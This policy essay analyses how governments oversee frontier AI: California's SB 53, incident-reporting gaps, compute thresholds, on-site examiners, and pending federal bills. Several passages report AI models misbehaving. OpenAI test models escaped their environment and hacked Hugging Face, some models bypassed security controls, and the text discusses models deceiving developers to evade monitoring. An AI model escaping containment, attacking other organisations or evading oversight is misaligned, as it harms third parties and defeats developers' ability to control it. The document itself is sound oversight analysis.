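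A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it looks for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. By the time it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

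These summaries are probably the most useful part of the law for early warning, because they cover models that outsiders cannot see. They are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. At METR's latest doubling time, the best models' time horizon would grow by about 77 percent between two quarterly summaries. The summaries are also confidential, so outsiders cannot find out whether the office knew more than the public about Anthropic's research acceleration in the summer of 2026.

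Developers must report what the law calls critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From January 2027, the office will produce an annual report with anonymised totals.

### Which incidents count?

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed this itself, although Californian law did not require it to, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold.

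Under SB 53, the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The one definition that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

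| Event | Report required in the EU? | Report required in California? |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a released model, and nobody is hurt | Yes, within 5 days under the code | No |
| A developer loses control of a released model, and one person dies | Yes, within 10 days under the code | Yes, within 15 days |
| Models in internal testing hack another company | Unclear if the model is not yet on the market | No, if nobody is hurt and the damage is limited |
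| A model deceives its developer in ordinary use | Only if serious harm follows | Yes, if catastrophic risk is materially higher |
| Internal models double the pace of research | Not as an incident | Not as an incident, though a quarterly summary may mention it |

The first row is the most surprising. A thief could hold a copy of a frontier model for months before using it, which would give a government time to warn likely victims, but California would receive no report until somebody was hurt. The drafters evidently considered a wider rule, because the same law's whistleblower protections use a definition that includes thefts causing only property damage.

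OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover a hack like the one at Hugging Face, but probably not the breach of OpenAI's own research systems that same month, because no other organisation was the victim.

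The gap was large. By 30 September OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball, 2026). Some of the models had bypassed security controls, while others may have made an online service less available. A regulator that received such cases as they happened could have tracked them over time, rather than learning of one famous hack in July and a large total two months later.

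### Trust, and who verifies

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policies, but that waiting for more evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under this approach, governments should therefore begin with rules that produce evidence. The law relies on companies to design and disclose their own precautions because they know most about the technology, and public bodies then check the companies' claims.

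The argument for making companies disclose information is good, but California's statute relies much more on trust than on verification. It gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer, test a model or demand the evidence behind a summary. A company may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes if it describes and justifies the removals and keeps the full version for five years. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law yields "disclosure of intentions" where verified compliance is needed.

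Outsiders can do some of the checking, because the law requires a large developer to follow its own published framework. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released its latest models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could check this only because OpenAI's promise was public. But the rule also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that drops a commitment need only publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

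The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01 percent of revenue, while the European maximum would be $300 million. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but face no fine under it if they fail to.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, did obtain more information about the Hugging Face hack, but slowly. His office opened an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI in early October and sued the company in November. According to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), the suit blames the hack on a lack of safeguards. A subpoena can force a company to hand over records it would rather keep private, but this one came more than two months after the hack. The attorney general must also already know what to ask about.

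Two newer Californian laws should make auditing easier, though neither requires developers to hire an auditor or verifier. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved verifiers, with criteria due in May 2027, and AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029 (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California needs stronger evaluation, fuller reports on serious incidents and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Eight days after their report, the state published recommendations that go further, including wider incident reporting and independent testing during training as well as at release (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Most of these proposals would need legislation.

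### Which employees does the law protect?

SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports and give the employee monthly updates on the investigation.

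These protections are strong, but they cover only the small group of employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a problem while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of protected employees.

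The law also limits who may receive the report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to deal with it. Outside evaluators such as METR are not included. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October were in a dispute over this kind of communication with outside evaluators, and one of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research. If governments intend to rely on outside evaluators, they should protect employees who answer the evaluators' questions.

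### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York and Illinois have followed California in passing AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The department's staff are used to judging what companies tell them about risk, which may help, though they have less experience with AI models.

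If the laws stay similar, a company can prepare one set of documents for all three states. But similar laws omit the same things, and a federal law could override them. SB 53, for example, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

The federal government relies on companies' promises. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September. A voluntary framework can be useful if companies take part, but unless it is published, outsiders cannot tell what the companies agreed to test, who sees the results or whether a company has kept its word.

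At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed a separate pact with the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes it as a plan for self-regulation that centres on independent audits and internal controls. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had circulated an early draft.

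The pact originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company also chooses its own auditor, as banks chose the firms that rated their mortgage bonds before 2008.

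### Below the threshold

Goodhart's boundary problem arises wherever a rule's coverage ends, and the AI laws' coverage ends at several points. The Californian law covers models that developers keep for internal use, but only through frameworks, summaries and the narrow list of incidents. The European definition excludes research models not yet on the market, so a company that used a powerful model only to build its successor could argue that it did not have to notify the authorities.

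Some capable models also need relatively little training compute. Many recent open-weight models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula from the earlier section. A model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 operations. That is just below the European threshold and less than a tenth of the Californian one.

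Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a stronger one, lowers the figure further. If training the stronger model took 2 × 10^26 operations, training a distilled model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 1.8 × 10^24, less than 1 percent as many. The distilled model might keep much of the stronger model's skill in the areas its developer cares about. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate training data, but this covers only producing the answers, not the 2 × 10^26 operations used to train the model that produced them.

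A company that downloads a frontier model and modifies it using little compute seems to have no duties under SB 53. Compute from both the original training and later changes counts toward whether a model is a frontier model, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the required amount. In Europe, the Commission's guidelines generally make the modifier responsible only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute.

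An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered modified models as well. According to a California Assembly analysis, a modification counted if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. This would have covered a company building a new product on a rival's model, but not someone who only removed a model's refusals, which takes a tiny fraction of that computation.

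### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open-weight models from abroad combine several of these gaps. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That was still more than double the previous version's 33 percent. By early December the model led the open-weight models on one independent index, as Sebastian Raschka noted in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

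Unless Moonshot publishes the model's training compute, outsiders cannot be sure which thresholds it crosses. European law requires a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a model above the EU threshold on the market there, and SB 53 makes no exception for foreign companies. But even if the model crosses both thresholds, a fine is hard to collect from a company with few assets in the jurisdiction, and withdrawing the model would achieve little once other people had copies.

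Incident reporting fails for open-weight models, whether American or Chinese, because their developers may never discover the incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can see what customers do with it, but one that publishes the weights cannot.

American companies already depend on such models. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open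 weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

A ban in federal contracts would protect the government's own systems but would not produce any reports. Suppose a hospital's software supplier adjusts a downloaded Chinese model and runs it on rented chips. The developer is abroad, the supplier has used too little computation to count as a frontier developer, and the hospital may not know which model it is using. All three could obey every rule described here without any government hearing about the model until something went wrong.

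### Are thresholds pushing AI outside the rules?

Capital rules encouraged banks to set up conduits, as the lack of conduits in Spain and Portugal suggests. Comparable evidence for AI is lacking, but the available evidence suggests that thresholds have had little effect so far.

The House report says companies choose Chinese models for their price, quality and ease of customisation, which are unrelated to avoiding SB 53. Developers would also gain little from avoiding the law compared with what banks gained from conduits. A developer that stayed below 10^26 operations would avoid some paperwork and the risk of a modest fine, but might end up with a worse model. Developers have good commercial reasons to distil models anyway, since small ones are cheaper to run.

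Stricter rules would change this calculation. If crossing a threshold meant months of delay, some developers would probably try to stay under it, and governments would have trouble noticing. They could look for a cluster of models just below the threshold, but even the best outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of three, which would hide the cluster. A model that used 9 × 10^24 operations could be estimated at anywhere between 3 × 10^24 and 2.7 × 10^25.

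The Commission is better placed to look because it can also ask developers below the systemic-risk threshold for their training compute, although many open-weight developers are exempt from keeping that documentation. Comparing exact figures from before and after the rules took effect would come closest to the Spanish and Portuguese evidence on banks. The Commission should start now, while there is still a period of weak incentives to compare with.

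### What should trigger the duties?

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. The threshold also spares small companies and makes it clear who is covered. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year with similar aims. Developers should be able to tell early and easily whether the law covers them, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. Compute is easy for developers to estimate early but hard for outsiders to verify. The department can only recommend changes, so an outdated threshold stays in force until the legislature acts.

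Hacker and colleagues object that such a threshold can miss a small system deep inside critical infrastructure and catch a huge model that hardly anyone uses. They also note that better training methods had undermined the EU's threshold before the rules were fully in place. They think the EU's Digital Services Act handles systemic risk better, because it puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whatever their technology. A similar test for AI would suit risks that arise when many people depend on the same system, but it would miss unreleased models.

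A capability threshold comes closest to what governments worry about, and it would treat a distilled model like any other. However, test results arrive late and can shift when the testers change the tasks, as GPT-5's time horizon did. A developer could also test less thoroughly to avoid the duties.

Rules based on the developer work better for internal use and research acceleration, because these concern everything a company does and may not center on a single model. A revenue test is easy to check against audited accounts, but California's version uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $400 million in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026 would not count as large until January 2027, whatever it built in 2026. A laboratory with rich investors and no sales would never count. Spending on research and computing would be a better measure in both cases.

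Because each trigger fails in different cases, governments should use them for different purposes. A company's spending could determine whether it has to answer questions, its planned training compute could determine when it must notify the government, and test results could determine how strict the precautions are. None of these triggers would cover models that people have already downloaded. For those, governments would have to rely on hospitals, power companies and other essential services to list them in a register of dependencies.

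## What powers, staff and data would real-time oversight need?

A developer can meet every reporting duty and still leave officials with old information. Suppose it reports each quarter, 45 days after the quarter ends. The figures are 45 days old when they arrive and 135 days old just before the next report replaces them 90 days later. If the capability they measure doubles every 105 days, slightly faster than METR's latest estimate for the time horizon, it will by then have grown by a factor of 2^(135 ÷ 105), or about 2.4.

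The same schedule works well enough for a credit boom, because company debt grows by only about one percentage point of GDP in 135 days, even at the pace that puts a country in the business red zone. But if a bank borrows overnight, even a week-old report may describe loans that no longer exist. Oversight is therefore real-time if the information arrives while officials can still act, and how soon that must be depends on how fast the danger develops.

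### How often should each figure arrive?

For anything that grows steadily, the interval between reports and the delay in delivering them determine how far officials can fall behind:

growth since the latest figure = 2^((interval + delay) ÷ doubling time)

With a doubling time of 105 days, the formula gives these results just before each new report arrives:

| Reporting schedule | Age of the latest figure | Growth since then |
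|---|---|---|
| Yearly, 45 days late | 410 days | 15 times |
| Quarterly, 45 days late | 135 days | 2.4 times |
| Quarterly, 5 days late | 95 days | 1.9 times |
| Monthly, 45 days late | 75 days | 1.6 times |
| Monthly, 5 days late | 35 days | 1.3 times |
| Weekly, 1 day late | 8 days | 1.05 times |

Monthly reports on capability are probably frequent enough, even though weekly ones look better in the table. No test can reliably detect a weekly rise of 5 percent, and METR's figure for a single model could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Even a monthly rise of about 22 percent would be hard to detect if the tasks kept changing, so developers should run the same private tasks each month and report the result for each task.

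The formula assumes steady growth, but Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability did not grow steadily. So a developer would also have to report immediately when a new model did much better than the last one.

Thefts and break-ins have no growth rate, so how quickly they need to be reported depends on how long other companies have to protect themselves, which may be hours. Data centre construction is a much slower signal. If a data centre takes 600 days to build, a yearly report delivered 45 days after the period it covers would include it at most 410 days after work began. Officials would still have about six months before it opened.

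| Signal | When officials need it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model, or a break-in by one | First notice within 24 hours | Other companies may be next |
| Alerts and logs from internal agents | At any time, on the company's own systems | There are too many to send, and most are trivial |
| Test results of the best internal models | Monthly, and at once after a jump | They may double in about 105 days |
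| Division of computing power, and AI's part in research | Monthly | A company can reassign its chips within a week |
| Essential services' dependence on each model | Quarterly | Operators change suppliers over months |
| Data-centre plans and spending | Yearly | Construction takes more than a year |

### Who has to answer

The Office of Financial Research had the legal power to collect repo data for years before it used that power. An AI regulator that had to propose a rule, wait for comments and then give companies time to prepare would face similar delays with every new question. It could instead have standing authority to order companies to provide new data within days, with each order lapsing after, say, 90 days unless the regulator turns it into a regular rule. Companies could then object after the first data arrive rather than before.

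The regulator would also need information from firms outside the perimeter. Suppose a start-up with no revenue rents 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. It would pass the European threshold of 10^25 operations in about 15 days and the Californian threshold of 10^26 in about 145. The start-up might not know that it had to report, or might choose not to. Its cloud provider would know about the rental from the first day and could report it in one line. Chip sellers, outside testers and the security firms that investigate break-ins have similar information.

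Regulators need common definitions as much as they need the power to request data. If two developers each use a tenth of their research computing to make models follow instructions, one may call this safety work and report 10 percent, while the other calls it product quality and reports nothing. Each model version also needs a unique identifier, similar to the legal entity identifier, because a company may use one name for several versions, and a test result is of little use if nobody knows which version hospitals are running.

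Investigators also need developers to keep records. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to report incidents, preserve forensic records and maintain the ability to shut their systems down, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*. The duty to preserve records may be the most useful for oversight, because without logs, an examiner who arrives a week after an incident has only the staff's recollections.

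### Examiners inside the company

Government examiners have worked in the offices of large American banks for decades. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 40 people from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, were assigned to JPMorgan Chase. METR's team at Anthropic was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and stayed for eleven weeks.

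The comparison makes bank supervision look a little more intensive than it was, because JPMorgan had some 260,000 employees, or about 2,400 for each examiner. At that ratio, a developer with 5,000 employees would get two examiners. It makes more sense to base staffing on the jobs to be done. Keeping one person on duty around the clock for incidents takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours. Overseeing a developer might also take six people to test models, four to check training records and the use of computing power, three to interview staff and attend safety meetings, and two lawyers. That makes 20 examiners, or 100 for five developers.

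The main advantage of examiners over a written report is that they can ask follow-up questions. An examiner who reads that agents completed 46 percent of delegated tasks can ask which tasks the researchers did not delegate. Examiners can also run their own tests on unannounced models and search the logs without telling the company in advance what they are looking for.

In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on derivatives that its chief investment office traded in London. The Times reported that none of the 110 examiners at the bank was based in that unit, and a Senate investigation later found that the bank had left data on the unit out of its regular reports to the Comptroller's office. To avoid similar gaps, examiners at an AI developer would need the right to access any team's systems, including those of teams the company considers unimportant.

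They may also come to see things as the company does. They eat in its canteen, depend on its staff for explanations and may hope to work there one day. David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed the New York Fed's supervision for its president in 2009 and found a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks, were reluctant to speak up and looked for consensus before acting. The tendency would probably be stronger in AI, where developers pay far more than governments and few other employers need the same skills. Even METR's small team at Anthropic included someone the company had offered a job.

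To keep examiners from favouring the banks they oversee, regulators rotate those in charge of large banks, and American law bars senior examiners from joining a bank they oversaw until a year after they leave the regulator. A government could copy both rules for AI, though a year without work in such a fast-moving field would put off good applicants unless the government kept paying them. It could also give the same data to a second team, which never visits the company, and ask it to reach its own conclusion. If the first team's conclusions are regularly more favourable to the company, that team may be biased.

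### Staff who can argue with a developer

Government examiners need enough technical expertise to follow a developer's arguments, because otherwise they have to accept them. AIG's supervisors had access to the swap contracts but thought them harmless. An AI developer might dismiss a test result by saying the task was faulty. This is sometimes true, so the government needs staff who can inspect the task and check.

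Congress dealt with a milder form of this problem by letting the main bank regulators set their own pay outside the general civil service scale. An AI regulator would need at least that freedom, and a large budget for AI use. At list prices, matching the usage of OpenAI's median researcher would cost about $600,000 per person over 250 working days. The American testing centre receives $10 million a year, which would cover that usage for 16 people if it paid no salaries.

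Secure computing is a further cost, and the government would have to choose where to test the model. Copying it to government machines would let examiners test it without the company watching, but would give thieves a second place to steal it from. If the model stays at the company, the company can see which tests the examiners run and could train the next version to pass them. A sealed set of machines on the company's premises, with the government holding the test questions and the company holding the model, would reduce both risks but take longer to set up than either of the simpler arrangements.

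### What the existing bodies have

The four public bodies that come closest to doing this work are the American centre, Britain's AI Security Institute, the EU's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services.

| Body | Resources | Access to developers | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISSI) | $10 million a year, no permanent director | Voluntary | In the Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House |
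| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year, and more than 100 technical staff by its own account in 2025 | Voluntary | Part of a government department |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its tasks | Legal powers to demand documents and test models | Part of the European Commission |
| California Office of Emergency Services | An agency mainly for fires, earthquakes and floods | Receives summaries and incident reports but cannot inspect | Under the governor |

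Britain has the most experience of testing frontier models but no power to require it. The EU's AI Office has that power, but only some of its staff work on frontier models because it also handles research funding and the rest of the AI Act. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, so the weakness of its centre is the most serious of the four.

That centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Until recently it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and some bills still use the old abbreviation, CAISI. The centre was struggling in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. A director who started in April lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director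 since. The centre has stopped publishing its research on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least part of the industry wants a stronger tester.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House to work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. A month after the Reuters article, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

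Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think the centre might gain influence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. Both could happen. The Associated Press did not report that anyone had changed a finding, and a small office that the president listens to may achieve more than a well-funded one that he ignores. But the new arrangement is much harder to defend because the centre no longer publishes its findings, so outsiders can't compare them with what the government does. The report contrasts this with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national standards.

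### When two governments want the same model

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. It wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the explanation "Because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British.

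The administration reversed its request within about three weeks, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). American developers may again give the institute early access.

The American concern was reasonable. If a model can find weaknesses in a country's defences, that country will want to fix them before anyone else sees the model, including its allies. But neither country has time to test in sequence. If each review takes 30 days, the second government learns of a danger a month later than it could have. The two countries could test together under an agreement on who may see which results. The British testers, who have about eight times the budget, might well find something the Americans had missed.

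The episode is a bigger problem for Britain than its short duration suggests, because the institute's warnings depend on companies that may refuse it access and on a foreign government that may ask them to refuse. The institute could reduce this dependence by thoroughly testing open-weight models, which nobody can withhold, but these are some months behind the best models.

A bill by Senator Adam Schiff and others, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, copies a law that has let companies and agencies exchange information on cyber threats for a decade, according to the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026). This would help with an attack on several companies at once, but less with information that embarrasses the company holding it, because the older law permits sharing but does not require it.

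### Three bills in Congress

By early December members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations and a power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in who would carry out inspections and what companies would need permission for.

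| Bill | Who tests | Main control | Main weakness for early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards | Inspectors can find a weakness that breaks no standard |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release | A company may already rely on the model internally |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government standards, before internal or external use | Most measures start after 18 months |

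The original FRONTIER Act of July was a bipartisan bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, though Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that any developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations would have owed transparency and incident reports. A developer with $50 million in revenue that had also spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months would have had to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. Counting spending improves on California's revenue test, but a laboratory with no sales would still have escaped the second set of duties. A yearly audit is frequent enough to check whether a company has sound procedures, which change slowly, but too infrequent for officials to learn much about the models.

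MONITOR's licence would give the government a clear point at which it could refuse a release. But research acceleration and theft can both happen before a company asks to release anything.

SAFE is closest to the examiner model. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, also propose civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would let the regulator limit the speed of capability growth or the inputs to development, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim et al. think the regulator could use this to ban fully automated AI research.

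A limit on how fast capabilities grow would be hard to enforce while estimates of a company's pace vary as widely as METR's did for Anthropic. A limit on computing power for research, or on what agents may do without a person's approval, is easier to check from records. The bill also allows these two limits, and a regulator would do better to start with them.

The 18-month wait is a serious flaw. At METR's latest doubling time of 110 days, the best models' time horizon would grow about 32-fold before most of the law took effect. The commerce secretary would have the emergency power almost from the start, but not the evaluators who were supposed to supply the evidence for using it. Placing a few examiners in each company within 60 days, even before they have standards to apply, would be better than waiting for a complete system.

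*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a narrower draft that Anthropic itself has circulated. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and only for certain causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The main problem for a government that wants to act during a buildup is the word "imminent", because a buildup is by definition the period before the danger is imminent.

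### Disclosing AI's part in AI research

None of this requires a company to tell the government every month how much of its research AI carries out. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would instead direct the American centre to track how far AI systems research and develop their successors on their own. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

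Disclosure would cost the least of the proposals and could start soonest, since OpenAI already publishes several of the figures. Its value depends on which figures the law names, because developers left to choose would probably report the share of their code written by AI. The law should require them to disclose the growth of a capability index, how they divide their computing power, and which decisions AI systems may make without a person's approval. The last of these isn't a number, but examiners could check it by watching how decisions are made.

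Unless someone checks the figures a company reports, regulators have only its word for them. In a letter to the Senate's leaders in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that transparency is not enough without binding federal standards, and that audits should be mandatory, independent and required before a company uses a model internally. They are right about the audits, but binding standards are harder to get right. Nobody yet knows which test results would show that a model is safe enough, and a weak legal standard can protect a company that meets it.

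### Cost, leaks and false alarms

Real-time oversight might cost roughly $250 million, 25 times what the American centre gets. Employing 100 examiners on site and 100 analysts elsewhere would cost $80 million, at $400,000 each including overheads. Giving them all as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher uses would add $120 million, and secure computing perhaps $50 million more. The cost is a weak objection for companies of this size. If five developers shared the bill, each would pay $50 million, about 1 percent of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024.

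This objection is stronger for small companies. The sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act responded by covering only companies with large investments in AI research, so that smaller firms could avoid what they called "unnecessary federal red tape", according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. That limit works for the costly duties, but a one-line notice about a large chip rental costs almost nothing, so there is no good reason to exempt anyone from it.

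Leaks are a more serious risk. An agency that knows every developer's weaknesses would be worth attacking, and its staff could unintentionally carry training methods from one company to the next. Examiners can limit the damage by reading sensitive records on the company's own systems and taking away only their conclusions. Somebody would still leak something eventually, but companies already suffer break-ins and their staff already move between rivals, so the agency should be judged by how much it adds to the existing risk.

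More data will also produce more false alarms. Suppose five developers each report ten figures a month, for a total of 600 a year, and each figure has a 5 percent chance of looking alarming by accident. Officials would face 30 false alarms a year. If they acted only when a second, independent check with the same error rate also raised an alarm, false alarms would fall to one or two. But if each check catches 80 percent of real dangers, requiring both would catch only 64 percent. Officials should therefore respond to the first signal with modest steps, such as telephoning the company and sending examiners to look, and require the second check only before more burdensome ones.

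### Too much power in one place

A government that sees every frontier model early, receives the test results in secret and can block a release has great power over the companies. An administration could delay a model because the company's founder had criticised the administration. If a model was able to find software flaws, the government could keep it for its own spies and tell the public that it was too dangerous to release. The quarrel over British testing was a mild example of how national interest can influence a safety decision.

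Besides the legal safeguards that Mehta proposes, separating the examiners from the officials who give orders would help, because a minister who wanted to stop a model would have to rely on someone else's written findings. An emergency order could lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it, and the government could be required to publish its reasons within a few months, with dangerous details removed. Testers from a second country would be another check, since one government cannot easily suppress a result that another has found independently.

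These limits would not stop a determined government with compliant courts, but they protect better than leaving the power undefined, because a government would then improvise in an emergency under fewer rules. The United States is already partly in that position. President Trump's AI task force announced in October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times, but Congress has passed no law defining an incident or saying how the government may use the reports.

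### Decide before the threshold

Frequent reports are wasted if the response is slow. Suppose officials receive monthly reports with figures up to 35 days old. They take two weeks to check an alarming figure and eight weeks to agree on a response, and the company then has 30 days to contest it. In the worst case, officials act 135 days after the figure was current, as late as with the most outdated quarterly report, and the capability has again grown by a factor of 2.4. If everyone had agreed on the response beforehand, officials could act within a week of the report, at most 42 days after the figure was current, and the capability would have grown by about 32 percent.

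Agreement is also easier to reach before a threshold is crossed, because nobody knows which company will cross it and each has some interest in a rule that would restrain its rivals. Afterwards, one company has billions of dollars at stake and a strong reason to argue that the test was faulty. Officials also have reasons to wait, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for research acceleration, no American law required the government to respond.

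Banking law has a precedent for automatic responses. In the 1980s American supervisors repeatedly gave failing savings banks more time, which made the eventual losses larger. Congress responded in 1991 with a rule called prompt corrective action. When a bank's capital falls below certain levels, its supervisor must restrict it, and when capital drops to 2 percent of assets, the supervisor must normally close the bank within 90 days. An automatic rule can't take effect until the measurement that triggers it changes, and reported capital falls late. Silicon Valley Bank's capital looked adequate until its last days, so the rule never applied.

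For AI, a first set of agreed actions might look like this:

- If someone steals a model, the regulator warns other developers and the likeliest victims within a day.
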